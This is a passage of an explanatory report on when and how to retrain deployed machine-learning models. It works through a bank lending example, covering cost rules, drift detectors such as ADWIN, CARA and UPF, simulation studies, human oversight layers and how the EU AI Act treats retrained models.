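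| Response | When it fits | Example at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Wait and keep checking | The rise may be due to chance, or there are too few labels | Draw another sample next quarter |
| Repair the data feed | The inputs are wrong | Correct how the system reads one employer's payslips |
| Recalibrate | The model still ranks applicants correctly, but its probabilities are too low or too high | Convert a score of 8% to 12% |
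| Move the decision threshold | The bank needs a quick fix for the same problem, or the costs of errors have changed | Refuse applicants above 6.6% instead of 10% |
| Retrain | Risk has changed more for some applicants than for others, or many applicants are of a kind the model rarely saw in training | Fit the model on recent loans |
| Return to an earlier version | The problem began with a new version | Reinstate last year's model |
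| Restrict use | The problem affects one group | Assess self-employed applicants without the score |
| Suspend use | The harm is serious and the cause unknown | Decide all applications without the system |

Recalibration converts the model's scores into new probabilities without changing how the applicants rank. A risk of 8% is odds of 0.087 to 1, and a risk of 12% is odds of 0.136 to 1, so the odds have grown by a factor of 1.57. If the odds have grown by the same factor for every applicant, an old score of 3% now means a risk of 4.6%, and an old score of 15% means 21.7%.

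The bank breaks even on a loan at a true risk of 10%, which now corresponds to an old score of 6.6%. Moving the threshold to 6.6% would lead to the same approvals as recalibrating. But officers would still see 8% for an applicant whose risk is 12%, which matters if they also use the score to set the size of the loan.

If risk has risen only among the self-employed, recalibrating everyone's scores would overstate the risk of employees. Retraining can correct the two groups differently, but it needs labels from after the change. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) proposes three conditions for retraining: a detector has confirmed the drift, at least 70% of the cases in the training window have labels, and the model's accuracy has fallen by a set amount. If a detector reports drift but one of the other conditions is not met, the system sends an alert and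 keeps the current model.

A lender may have to wait a long time to meet the condition on labels. If the bank wants a year's worth of loans made after the change, with known outcomes for 70% of them, it will need more than 20 months. The first outcomes take 12 months to arrive, and the rest of the 70% take just over eight more. In the meantime the bank could restrict use of the score for self-employed applicants, or refuse more of them on the basis of early missed payments.

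Sadeghian and colleagues also explain why retraining is the wrong response to corrupted data. The relation the model should learn has not changed, so adapting to the corruption is "an error rather than a repair". If the bank's system started to record monthly incomes as yearly ones, a retrained model would learn that people with tiny incomes repay reliably. It would then misjudge people who really have tiny incomes, and its scores would be wrong again as soon as someone fixed the feed.

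### When retraining is worth its cost

Retraining is worthwhile if the harm it is likely to prevent before the next update exceeds its full cost:

chance of success × extra wrong decisions per month × cost of each × months until the next update > cost of retraining

At the bank, if the system's error rate rises from 5% to 8%, about one extra application per 100 is decided wrongly after the officers' overrides, or 33 a month. If each wrong decision costs an average of €500, they cost about €16,700 a month in total, and a €60,000 retraining pays off after 3.6 months. If the retraining has only a 60% chance of working, the expected saving is €10,000 a month and the retraining pays off after six months. If the team also needs two months to build and test the new model, retraining is worthwhile only if the next scheduled update is more than eight months away.

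Besides computing, the full cost of retraining includes collecting and cleaning data and the work of the experts who deploy and maintain the model, according to *When to retrain a machine learning model* (Regol, Schwinn and colleagues, 2025). The paper also notes that a new model generally brings a higher risk. The bank's €60,000 might consist of 1,000 hours of staff time at €50 an hour and €10,000 for computing and outside checks. It excludes the monitoring that raised the alarm, because the bank has already paid for that.

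The result depends heavily on the average cost of a wrong decision, which is hard to estimate. €500 is plausible if most people whom the bank approves by mistake still repay. The earlier examples used €3,000 for an error that officers miss. At that figure, the extra errors would cost €100,000 a month and retraining would pay off in less than three weeks.

The bank should also compare retraining with the best cheaper alternative. If recalibration would remove half of the extra errors for a few thousand euros, the bank should count only the other half as a benefit of retraining. Retraining would then take 7.2 months to recover its cost, even if it were certain to work.

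Regol and colleagues extend the cost rule to a series of decisions. They express the cost of retraining as a ratio, α = *c* ÷ (*e* × *N*), where *c* is the cost of one retraining, *e* the cost of one error and *N* the number of predictions in each period. For the bank, α is 0.036 per month, which means that one retraining costs as much as an extra error rate of 3.6 percentage points for a month. The best plan is the one that minimises:

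*e* × *N* × (α × number of retrainings + sum of the error rates in all periods)

They also prove that the best plan over *T* periods never includes more than *T* − √(α ÷ *L*) retrainings, where *L* is the most that one more period of training data can change the error rate. If the bank's model declines slowly, with *L* at 0.1 percentage points a month, the square root is 6, so the bank should not retrain at all when planning for less than seven months. Over a longer period, the bank still has to compare the costs, because the formula can only rule retraining out.

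### When applicants bear the harm

So far, the example has counted only the bank's own losses. Suppose instead that all the extra errors are refusals of people who would have repaid, and that the bank loses €100 of profit on each. The loss is then €3,300 a month, and retraining takes 18 months to pay off. A bank that updates its model every year would not retrain early to avoid this loss.

But an applicant the bank wrongly refuses might pay €900 more to borrow elsewhere. If the bank includes this loss, each wrong refusal costs €1,000 and retraining pays off in 1.8 months. The bank probably won't, because the loss doesn't appear in its accounts. Its repayment data don't show wrong refusals either, so it may underestimate both how often they happen and how much harm each one does.

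Some harms don't belong in this calculation. Article 20 of the AI Act requires the provider to deal with a non-conforming system even if the remedy costs more than it saves. If the model has begun to discriminate unlawfully, the bank can use the cost rule to choose between retraining and withdrawing it, but not to justify leaving it as it is.

### Retraining needlessly and failing to retrain

The team can retrain when it shouldn't, which incurs unnecessary computing costs, or fail to retrain when it should, which leaves it with a stale, inaccurate model (Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, 2023, *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models*).

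At the bank, a needless retraining wastes €60,000 and may create errors for applicants whom the old model scored correctly. It also takes staff time that the bank may need when real drift occurs. Dasari found a similar problem in simulations that limited the number of retrainings. Policies that retrained whenever errors passed a threshold used most of their retrainings in response to random noise before the drift began.

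Failing to retrain would leave the bank with 400 extra wrong decisions a year, at a cost of €200,000. This mistake is also easier to overlook than a needless retraining, because the cost of retraining appears in the budget, while nobody sees the cost of the wrong decisions unless reviewers keep checking files.

Suppose the next update is a year away, and retraining costs €60,000 and saves €200,000 if it works. The bank should then retrain if the chance of success is above 30%. Of all alarms, 64% are real, but if half of those come from data faults that retraining can't fix, the chance of success is only 32%. Retraining after every alarm would then gain the bank an average of €4,000 per alarm. If the team could first identify the cases where retraining works, and retrain only in those, the average gain would be €44,800 before the cost of diagnosis. The bank could therefore spend up to about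 €40,000 diagnosing each alarm and still gain more than by retraining every time.

Simulations by Sadeghian and colleagues give more mixed support for caution. They compared their three-condition policy, which can also return to an earlier version, with simpler ones on 13 streams of data. When a retraining cost no more than one wrong prediction, policies that retrained freely did best on every stream. When it cost as much as 100 wrong predictions, similar to the 120 wrong decisions it costs at the bank, the three-condition policy beat retraining after every detected change on five of the 13 streams and retraining on a fixed schedule on six.

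The researchers designed one stream, with subtly corrupted data, to test the value of returning to an earlier version of the model. Even on that stream, the cautious policy did worse than the policies that simply retrained. However, it diagnosed problems automatically, using statistics about the data and the errors. A person can also open the payslips or telephone the data supplier.

### How teams decide in practice

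Many teams retrain on a fixed schedule. In *Operationalizing Machine Learning*, Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2022) interviewed 18 machine-learning engineers, who retrained their models at intervals ranging from an hour to a few months. None reported a scientific procedure for choosing the interval. One started a new training run as soon as the last finished, every three to four hours. Another's team retrained every day so that poor performance would never last longer than a day.

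Daily retraining is reasonable if it is cheap and labels arrive quickly, but the bank's labels take a year to arrive. Some of the engineers also had to wait for people to label new data before they could retrain. Several kept an older or simpler model ready to use while they looked for a fault.

Alarms were of limited use to these engineers. One said nobody knew what values should trigger them. Another, who worked in finance, found that data-monitoring metrics could help explain a drop in performance afterwards but probably not prevent one.

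Elsewhere, people outside the modelling team report problems. Practitioners told Leest and colleagues that they had learned of errors through "an angry phone call", and one said, "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool." Such complaints can reveal a fault that no metric covers, but they probably won't reveal a slow rise in risk across thousands of borrowers.

Staff may also disagree about whether anything is wrong. Leest and colleagues report that data scientists often checked whether predictions matched population frequencies, whereas business staff checked whether the system triggered the number of actions they wanted. If interest rates rose and a recalibrated model correctly refused more applicants, the bank's data scientists might be satisfied while its sales managers asked for a new model.

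Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, surveyed 91 practitioners in 11 countries:

| Main way of monitoring | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Automated | 47% |
| Manual | 19% |
| User feedback | 9% |
| A combination | 2% |
| No monitoring | 23% |

Most respondents said they could find and fix a problem within days. The most common answer was one to two days (44%), and 12% needed more than a week. These times also cover slow servers and crashes, which are much easier to notice than drift. For declining performance, respondents mentioned retraining, adjusting the model's settings and returning to an earlier version. For data problems, they also mentioned repairing the pipeline. The survey does not report how often they chose each remedy or whether it worked. The researchers recruited respondents through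 social media and a paid survey site, so these percentages may not hold for the whole industry.

None of these studies measures how often people are right when they decide to retrain. Dasari compares automatic policies only with one another, as do Sadeghian and colleagues. There seems to be no study comparing people's retraining decisions with an automatic rule, although one may exist in the medical or banking literature. The gap is serious because the case for automating the decision rests partly on the claim that a rule would do better than the people who decide now.

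Such a study would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could show modelling teams a real system's records up to a certain date and ask whether they would retrain. They could then run the old model and a retrained one on the later data and calculate what each choice would have cost. For lending, the comparison would leave out applicants the bank had refused, but it would still give a first estimate of how often teams make each of the two errors.

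### Retraining as a form of oversight

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, offer a framework for deciding who should make such decisions. They define human oversight more broadly than Article 14 of the AI Act does, and include retraining among the ways to intervene. The framework has at least three layers:

- Real-time oversight corrects or stops single outputs, as the bank's loan officers do.
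- Systemic oversight looks at results over many cases. The people responsible for it can recalibrate, redesign or retrain the system, or change how the organisation uses it.
- Compliance oversight enforces the law and contracts. For example, a hospital's compliance officer could use patient reports to order a retraining.

People in one layer can pass a problem to another. A loan officer who keeps seeing misread incomes would correct each case and also report the pattern to the modelling team, which can fix it.

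In the framework's example of an AI system that helps radiologists read head scans, senior radiologists, clinical safety staff and system designers review the results at set intervals, such as weekly or monthly, and after incidents and software updates. They try to separate random variation from bias or drift, and judge how widespread, persistent and harmful the problem is. They then follow an agreed procedure, which may involve a safety review board, and record their reasons. They can retrain the model, or restrict or suspend its use. Review boards appear only in this example, so the framework does not prescribe one for every system.

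A board combines knowledge that no single member has. Radiologists know which errors endanger patients, and designers know whether retraining is likely to correct them. But a board takes time to meet, and each month of delay would cost the invented bank €16,700. Gaube and colleagues also warn that responsibility can become diffuse. When they applied their template to a hiring system, they found this risk between two people who both had formal oversight duties.

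The framework does not specify how large a decline justifies retraining. Gaube and colleagues used it to describe oversight in four fields, including air traffic control and insulin delivery, but did not measure whether it improves decisions.

The bank could adopt the division into layers and add the cost rule. The head of the modelling team could restrict or suspend the system without waiting for a meeting. A small board would decide whether to retrain. One named person would be responsible for the result, and another for estimating applicants' losses, which the bank's accounts leave out. Before each decision, the board would write down the suspected cause and its estimate for each term in the cost rule. A year later, it could compare those estimates with what happened to see how good its decisions had been.

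## Retraining triggered by performance metrics

A trigger is a rule that starts retraining without a person deciding on the occasion. The invented bank could turn its quarterly check into one: if reviewers find 27 or more wrong recommendations among 383 files, a program starts fitting a new model that night. The argument for working this way has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People notice that a model has got worse late, at great expense and inconsistently.
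2. A performance metric registers the decline directly.
3. Retraining repairs the model.
4. Therefore, the metric should start the retraining.

### How far the premises hold

Even careful people often notice problems late. If the bank checks once a quarter, a problem that begins the day after a check can continue for three months before anyone looks. A program can recalculate an error rate after every case at almost no cost, and it always responds to the same figures in the same way. The argument about expense is weaker, because most of the money goes on re-examining files, and a trigger would still need the results of that work. The claim that people also decide less well than a rule remains untested.

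A metric shows a decline directly if the true answer arrives soon and without human effort. For a model that predicts whether a flight will be late, the answer is available the same day. The bank has no such metric, since its repayment outcomes arrive a year late and it knows its share of wrong recommendations only because people reopen files.

Whether retraining helps depends on why the model's performance fell. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis describe a situation in which the relation between data and outcome stays the same, but the model receives more cases near the boundary between its two possible answers, where it makes most of its mistakes. Its error rate rises, yet a model fitted to new data would be no better. This could happen to the bank if a comparison website sent it more applicants close to its break-even risk. *Pseudo-Label-Triggered Retraining from Forecast Errors for Online Time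 Series Forecasting* (2026) proposes a trigger that learns from recent forecast errors to predict whether performance is about to fall, rather than reacting to every detected change in the data.

Even if all three premises were true, the metric could trigger an investigation instead of retraining. Retraining immediately makes sense if it is cheap, labels arrive quickly and a bad new model does little harm, as with an hourly price forecast. At the bank, one retraining costs €60,000, and diagnosing each alarm first was worth far more than retraining after every alarm.

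### Schedules, thresholds and change detectors

A fixed schedule does not depend on performance. The team decides how many retrainings its budget allows and spaces them evenly, for example every 500 cases if the budget allows 20 over 10,000 cases. This avoids false alarms, but the team cannot respond to a sudden change until the next scheduled retraining.

With an error threshold, the program calculates the share of wrong predictions among the most recent ones with known outcomes, say the last 200. If that share exceeds a set limit, it starts retraining. Someone has to choose the limit and the number of predictions, and a poor choice of either leads to false alarms or slow reactions.

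ADWIN, short for "adaptive windowing", is a change detector that adjusts how far back it looks. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, designed it so that nobody would have to guess in advance how fast conditions change. Grulich, Saitenmacher and colleagues, in *Scalable Detection of Concept Drifts on Data Streams with Parallel Adaptive Windowing*, set out how it works. Applied to a model's errors, the steps are:

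1. Add the newest result, right or wrong, to a window of past results.
2. Split the window into an older and a newer part, trying every split that leaves both parts large enough.
3. Compare the error rates of the two parts at each split.
4. If any difference is too large to put down to chance, report drift, drop the oldest results and check again.
5. Otherwise, keep the whole window and let it grow.

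The user sets only δ, which controls how readily the detector reports drift. In the original version, the difference between the two error rates has to exceed:

√(ln(4*n* ÷ δ) ÷ (2*m*)), where *m* = 1 ÷ (1/*n*₀ + 1/*n*₁)

Here *n* is the number of results in the window, and *n*₀ and *n*₁ are the sizes of its two parts. With 250 results in each part and δ at 0.002, the error rates have to differ by about 24 percentage points for ADWIN to report drift. With a short window, ADWIN therefore rarely reports drift by chance, but it can miss a serious decline.

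### Rules that take cost into account

None of these three rules considers whether a retraining is worth its price. CARA, the cost-aware retraining algorithm by Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, compares that price with the cost of keeping an old model. To estimate the cost of keeping it, CARA looks at recent cases with known outcomes and gives more weight to those that resemble the cases the model now has to predict:

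staleness cost of one prediction = average over labelled cases of (similarity to the new case × error on the labelled case)

CARA adds up these costs for all new cases and subtracts the same sum for the model's training data. The difference shows how much worse the model has become for the cases it receives. In the paper's example, an estate agent's customers ask only about mansions, so if prices change only for studio flats, CARA's result gives little reason to retrain.

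The administrator then states how many wrong predictions one retraining is worth. CARA replays historical data to find the staleness limit that would have minimized total cost, then retrains whenever staleness reaches that limit. One variant adds up staleness since the last retraining, and another finds the best fixed interval from the historical data.

Mahadevan and Mathioudakis tested CARA on synthetic data and on three real datasets. The table shows how far each rule's cost exceeded that of the best possible decisions in hindsight, averaged over a range of retraining costs:

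| Rule | Electricity prices | Flight delays | Forest cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARA, staleness limit | 8% | 6% | 26% |
| CARA, best fixed interval | 64% | 5% | 38% |
| ADWIN | 286% | 86% | 74% |
| Never retrain | 17% | 141% | 189% |

CARA saved money mainly by retraining less. On the electricity data, it retrained 2.4 times on average, compared with 20 times for ADWIN. According to the paper's abstract, CARA is also more accurate than drift detectors, but on average every variant of CARA was less accurate than ADWIN on all three real datasets. On forest cover, the version with a staleness limit was 66% accurate, compared with 80% for ADWIN. The cost comparison also favours CARA because it measures the cost of an old model by CARA's own staleness estimate, not by the errors the model went on to make.

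UPF, the forecasting method by Regol and colleagues, estimates a new model's accuracy before anyone trains it. It uses a small collection of past models, each fitted at a different date and tested on later data. A simple regression fitted to these results predicts accuracy from the training date, the test date, the time between them and how much the data have shifted. UPF then forecasts the total cost up to a chosen horizon, once for retraining now and once for keeping the current model. Because the forecasts are uncertain, each cost is a range of possible values. UPF chooses the option with the lower 95th percentile, which guards against unexpectedly high costs. It adds each new result to its data and repeats the calculation in the next period.

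On seven datasets, five of them real, UPF had the lowest combined cost on six, and CARA was slightly better on flight delays. The size of the advantage varied greatly. On photographs of wild animals, UPF's cost was 18% below that of the next best method, but on a dataset of fake restaurant reviews the difference was about 0.1%. The results for electricity prices show how it adapts to the cost of retraining:

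| Method | Cheap retraining: number | Accuracy | Total cost | Expensive retraining: number | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 1.0 | 70% | 2.47 | 1.0 | 70% | 3.27 |
| CARA | 0.3 | 66% | 2.73 | 0 | 65% | 2.78 |
| UPF | 2.5 | 75% | 2.24 | 0.1 | 68% | 2.69 |
| Perfect foresight | 5.6 | 83% | 1.93 | 0 | 66% | 2.68 |

When retraining was expensive, UPF came close to the best possible result, mostly by not retraining the model. When retraining was cheap, a schedule chosen with perfect foresight would have retrained more than twice as often as UPF and reached 83% accuracy instead of 75%. In these tests, each period's labels were available before the next decision, but at the bank they would not be.

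### A controller that can wait or go back

Sadeghian and colleagues' November 2026 controller chooses whether to retrain the model, alert a person or return to an earlier model. It uses its three conditions, on drift, labels and lost accuracy, only to decide whether to retrain.

A retrained model must then pass a two-stage trial. The controller sends one case in five to the new model until 300 of those cases have labels. If the new model passes this first stage, it handles every case until another 600 have labels, while the old model makes predictions in the background for comparison. The controller goes back to the old model if the new one does clearly worse, if it does no better than always giving the most common answer, or if the incoming data look corrupted. If the data look corrupted, the controller also blocks retraining until they look clean again or a time limit runs out.

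The researchers measured the cost of one retraining in wrong predictions. On four of their 13 data streams, they found a range of costs within which the controller clearly beat retraining after every detected drift, retraining on a schedule and never retraining:

| Data stream | Cost of one retraining, in wrong predictions |
|---|---|
| Electricity prices, with corrupted data followed by drift | 41 to 1,013 |
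| Forest cover | 146 to 1,706 |
| Forest cover, with gradual drift added | 162 to 1,984 |
| Electricity prices, with abrupt drift added | 237 to 961 |

Retraining freely was better below each range, and never retraining was better above it. The other nine streams had no such range, or its limits were unclear.

The controller was good at avoiding needless retraining. On the electricity stream with abrupt drift added, it retrained twice on average before that drift began, whereas the policy of retraining after every detected drift did so 17 times. Some of those retrainings may have been justified, since the original data also contained drift. On a stream of poker hands with no drift, the controller never retrained, while the schedule did so 379 times. The trial was less successful. Removing it improved results on 11 of the 13 streams when one retraining was counted as no worse than one wrong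 prediction, because the trial had rejected many new models that would have helped.

The controller would be very slow at the bank because it waits for labels once before retraining and again in each of the trial's two stages. Repayment outcomes take 12 months, so one cycle would last more than three years. The bank could use reviewers' verdicts in the trial instead. Reviewing 900 files at 10 minutes each would take 150 hours and cost €7,500, but the bank would not learn from the verdicts whether the new model estimates risk better.

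### A fixed schedule against two triggers

Dasari compared a fixed schedule, an error threshold, ADWIN and a model that never retrained in 3,933 simulated runs. The runs used synthetic data, network attack records and loans from the American lender LendingClub. Drift was abrupt, gradual or recurring, with conditions switching back and forth. Each retraining rule could retrain at most 5, 10 or 20 times, and a new model came into use after a delay of 3 to 2,050 cases. In half the design the model stayed frozen between retrainings, and in the other half it also made a small update after every case.

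With frozen models, the schedule did best after abrupt and gradual drift. The table gives the average accuracy on the synthetic data after drift began:

| Rule | Abrupt | Gradual | Recurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

Before rounding, the schedule led the threshold by 8.6 percentage points and ADWIN by 9.0 after abrupt drift, and by 9.8 and 16.0 points respectively after gradual drift. All four differences were statistically significant. Under recurring drift, both triggers did slightly better than the schedule because they could respond soon after each switch, but these differences could be due to chance.

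The schedule also led on the real data. Its largest lead was 27 points over ADWIN, on network attacks with abrupt drift. On the LendingClub loans, the data most like the bank's, the schedule averaged 70.4%, ADWIN 69.2% and the threshold 66.7%. A lead of about one point over ADWIN is a weak reason to prefer a schedule, especially as Dasari had only three versions of each real stream. However, the schedule's results on the loans varied about a third as much from run to run as the threshold's.

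Continuous small updates removed almost all of these differences. In 54 comparisons with these updates, no rule beat another rule or never retraining by a margin that Dasari counted as practically important. On the synthetic data, every rule averaged between 77.1% and 77.4%. On the loan data, never retraining averaged 71.5% and scheduled retraining 70.2%, because each full retraining used only recent data and briefly discarded what the model had learned before. The bank could not easily use continuous updates, since each one would rely on a loan made at least a year earlier. Nobody could check a finished version before use either, because the model would change after every case.

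A rule could not start a retraining while another was under way. With a delay of 520 cases, a schedule meant to retrain every 500 cases therefore skipped every second retraining, but its accuracy after abrupt or gradual drift fell by less than one point. Surprisingly, the same delay helped the error threshold. Its accuracy after abrupt drift rose from 49.3% with a delay of 11 cases to 71.7%, about the same as the schedule's. The delay blocked some of the early false alarms, which left retrainings for when they were needed. A minimum wait between retrainings might therefore fix much of what was wrong with the threshold, but Dasari did not test one.

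The study has other limits. It used only a simple linear model, and labels arrived immediately after each prediction. Dasari expects late labels to make triggers worse. The fixed budget also favours a schedule, because a schedule is designed not to use up the budget too early. In an emergency, a company could approve an extra retraining. The simulation included no human decision-makers.

More elaborate triggers may do better than the two that Dasari tested. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026) describes a policy that learns when to retrain even though labels arrive late. The policy outperformed common rules, including a fixed schedule with the same number of retrainings. In *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026), regular retraining over nine years was slightly more accurate than a drift trigger, with an AUROC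 of 0.661 against 0.641. But the paper reports a cost of 45 units for regular retraining and only 12 for the trigger's interventions. (It lists those interventions as one retraining and two recalibrations, which would cost only 7 units by its own price list.) The trigger was the better choice there if cost matters more than accuracy.

### Why the triggers misfired

The error threshold failed mainly because it reacted to chance. On the synthetic data, the model was wrong in 23.8% of cases before any drift, and Dasari's rule retrained when more than 27% of the last 200 predictions were wrong. The margin of 3.2 points looks safe beside the standard deviation that Dasari reports, which is 1.2 points. But that figure describes how much the average error rate differed between whole runs. An error rate calculated from only 200 cases varies much more:

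√(0.238 × 0.762 ÷ 200) = 0.0301, or about 3.0 percentage points

The limit was therefore only 1.06 standard deviations above the normal error rate, and about 14% of values in a normal distribution lie above that point. The 5,000 cases before the drift contain 25 separate windows of 200 cases, so the rule should raise 3 to 4 false alarms. The probability of at least one is about 98%.

In practice the rule did worse than the calculation predicts. With frozen models and a delay of 11 cases, it retrained an average of 11.7 times before the drift and never afterwards. The three budgets (5, 10 and 20) also average 11.7, so it had used every retraining it was allowed. The extra alarms have several likely causes. The rule checked after every case, not once per 200. Unless the program cleared its records after a retraining, the old model's errors could set off another alarm immediately. A new model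 fitted to a small amount of recent data may also have been less accurate than the one it replaced.

A limit of 35% would have avoided many of these alarms. By the same calculation, fewer than one window in 5,000 would exceed it by chance. It would still have caught the abrupt drift after about 80 cases, because the frozen model's error rate rose to about 51%, enough to push the average over the last 200 cases past 35%. Dasari tried 35% but chose 27%, using a procedure that allowed at most one false alarm in the calibration runs and then favoured the fastest reaction. A limit that works on one stream can also fail on another. With identical settings, two streams used up all five retrainings before the drift and a third used all five after it. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that limits are hard to set than that triggers are bad in principle.

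ADWIN had the opposite problem of needing too large a change. With Dasari's settings, a window of 500 results and a δ of 0.002, the original formula requires the error rates of the older and newer halves to differ by about 24 percentage points. The abrupt drift raised the frozen model's error rate by about 27 points, just enough to detect. The gradual drift spread a similar rise over 1,000 cases, so the two halves would have differed by only about 7 points at any time. A person could easily have seen the rise on a graph of the error rate.

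### Objections and replies

A retraining trigger that waits for labels, in this case repayment outcomes, can't detect a change in risk before the bank's staff do. appliedAI Institute's *Model Monitoring*, an engineering guide to the AI Act, suggests using tools that estimate performance without labels when labels are missing. Such tools usually rely on the model's own probabilities, so they can work well when the mix of applicants changes but fail when the same applicants become riskier. For example, if higher interest rates mean that applicants scored at 8% now have a true risk of 12%, the tool will still use 8% in its estimate.

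**Harm to subgroups.** Suppose the bank's error rate falls from 4% to 3% for employees but rises from 14% to 23% for the self-employed, who make up a tenth of applicants. The overall rate stays at 5%, so it triggers no alarm. Sadeghian and colleagues warn that retraining can entrench such harm if only aggregate metrics trigger it, and suggest adding conditions for subgroups. These would help the bank notice the problem but would also cause more false alarms. Even then, retraining may not help the self-employed, because fitting a model to minimise total errors gives little weight to a tenth of applicants.

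The inputs in Dasari's fraud data shifted without consistently making the model less accurate, so a trigger based on input changes might have caused needless retraining. Monitoring errors instead requires labels and does not always prevent false alarms. On the same data, where only 3.5% of transactions were fraudulent, ADWIN monitored errors but still used up its whole budget before the drift in 51 of 54 trial settings. Dalle Lucca Tosi and Theobald (2023) report that drift detectors generally miss few real changes but raise many false alarms. However, ADWIN failed to detect gradual drift in Dasari's simulations, so detectors can also miss important changes.

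A retraining trigger based on defaults would not fire if the bank's model became too strict with self-employed people, because wrongly refused applicants never appear in the repayment records. If something else triggered retraining, the new model would learn from records shaped by the old model's decisions, in which successful self-employed borrowers were rare, and might refuse even more of them. Retraining by hand has the same problem because it uses the same records, but automation can make it worse by repeating the cycle more often without anyone having to look at the approval figures in between. A rule could require a person's approval whenever a new model would refuse many more people in any group.

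**Manipulated data.** Automatic retraining gives outsiders a way to influence the next model. A fraud ring could take out small loans under a particular kind of profile and repay them all, wait for the bank to retrain, and then borrow large sums under the same profile. The usual defences are to filter the incoming data and test each new model before use. Sadeghian and colleagues' filter caught 99.9% of crudely corrupted cases but only 0.5% of those designed to escape it. The trial, meant to catch the harm that the filter missed, sent the controller back to an earlier model in most runs, but the controller still did worse than simple retraining. These tests used corrupted data but did not include an attacker who adapts. The fraud ring's records would look even more normal because every repayment in them is real, though a fraud investigator might notice that the borrowers share an address.

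Some of these objections count more against automation than others. Late labels and distorted records would also cause problems for the bank's modelling team. The risks to subgroups and from manipulation are more specific to automated retraining, because a person who reviews each retraining can notice things that no one thought to measure.

### What people still have to choose

Even a fully automatic trigger depends on choices that people make beforehand:

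| Rule | What someone has to set |
|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | The interval |
| Error threshold | The limit and the number of recent cases |
| ADWIN | Which results to watch and how readily to report drift |
| CARA | The cost of a retraining in wrong predictions, and how to measure similarity between cases |
| UPF | The cost of a retraining relative to errors, the planning horizon and the degree of caution |
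| Sadeghian and colleagues' controller | The conditions for retraining, the size of the trial and the limits for going back |

Someone also has to choose the metric and decide what counts as an error. If the bank's trigger uses loan defaults, it cannot react to wrongful refusals. If it uses reviewers' verdicts, a hurried team that misses errors could prevent a needed retraining.

The settings matter as much as the choice of rule. Sadeghian and colleagues changed their controller's settings one at a time on two groups of data streams, and 10 of the 21 changes helped in one group but hurt in the other. The bank would therefore have to test settings that worked elsewhere on its own records before using them, and repeat the test when conditions change. UPF seems less sensitive in one respect, because Regol and colleagues report that a wrong estimate of the relative cost of retraining did not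 greatly affect its results.

That estimate also depends on a judgement about whose losses matter. If a wrong refusal costs the bank €100 in lost profit, a €60,000 retraining costs as much as 600 wrong refusals. At that ratio, the cautious controller beat the simpler policies on all four streams. If the bank also counts the applicant's €900 loss, a retraining costs only as much as 60 wrong refusals. At that ratio, the cautious controller beat the simpler policies on just one stream, and on each of the other three at least one policy that retrained more freely did better. Leaving out applicants' losses therefore makes an automatic rule retrain too rarely, and the program that applies the rule cannot detect the omission.

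The guide from appliedAI Institute lists reports, alerts and retraining as possible results of a monitoring system. It links this to Article 14(4)(e) of the AI Act, on the grounds that seeing a model degrade lets people intervene and start retraining. This is a broad reading of a provision about intervening in a system's operation or stopping it. It also assumes that a person starts the retraining, so it gives little support to an automatic trigger.

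The bank could reasonably retrain once a year on a fixed date and have the quarterly metric trigger a review by the modelling team between those dates. A program could draw the sample, calculate the error rates for each group and prepare a candidate model, while the team looked for the cause and decided whether to go ahead. Dasari suggests a related hybrid, in which triggers add retrainings to a regular schedule, but leaves it to future work.

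## Putting a retrained model into use under the AI Act

"Automated retraining" can mean that a program starts the training, checks the new model, replaces the version in use, or does all of these. The invented bank could automate only some of these steps. For example, a program might train a new model every March and test it overnight, while the old one keeps scoring applications until someone approves the change.

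The AI Act does not require a person to start the training. But Article 10 requires training data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors, so the bank has to control the data even if a program decides when to retrain.

The provider must check the new model, but the Act doesn't require a person to do the checking. Article 17, in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, requires the provider to have written procedures for testing the system before, during and after development, and for managing modifications. Article 9 requires tests against metrics and thresholds that the provider has defined beforehand, which a program can run. A person is still responsible for the tests, because the provider's quality management system must allocate responsibilities among managers and staff.

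The Act requires a person to approve the replacement only if the new model is a substantial modification. In that case, the provider must carry out a new conformity assessment and issue a new declaration of conformity, which a named person signs. If it isn't, the bank must still correct any accuracy figures in the instructions for use that retraining changes.

### What counts as a substantial modification

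Under Article 3(23), a change after release is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or modifies the intended purpose that the provider assessed. Those requirements include rules on data, accuracy and human oversight.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a June 2026 paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, applies these tests to a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. Companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported the paper's series or gave input to it. CERRE states that they bear no responsibility for the contents. But the paper recommends against a broad definition of substantial modification, and a narrow one would benefit companies that often update their software.

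In the clearest case, the retailer's personnel department also starts using the system for internal promotions, feeds in attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos. CERRE considers this likely to be a substantial modification, because the purpose has changed and the new data and functions may alter the system's accuracy and risks. It is less clear whether only extending the system from entry-level jobs to every job the retailer advertises would also be one. The invented bank would face the same doubt if it began to use its loan scores for credit cards.

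In another variant, the personnel department periodically retrains the model on the latest twelve months of job applications, and performance may shift slightly across demographic groups. The purpose and the kind of data stay the same, so only the compliance test matters. CERRE does not decide the case, but suggests that official guidance should consider whether a change significantly affects performance, bias, robustness or interpretability.

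The error rates for each group matter here because they can diverge while the overall rate stays the same. Suppose the old model wrongly rejected 7% of suitable women and 7% of suitable men, and the retrained one rejects 9% of the women and 5% of the men. An authority would have good reason to consider that four-percentage-point gap substantial, whereas a gap of 0.2 points could easily be due to chance.

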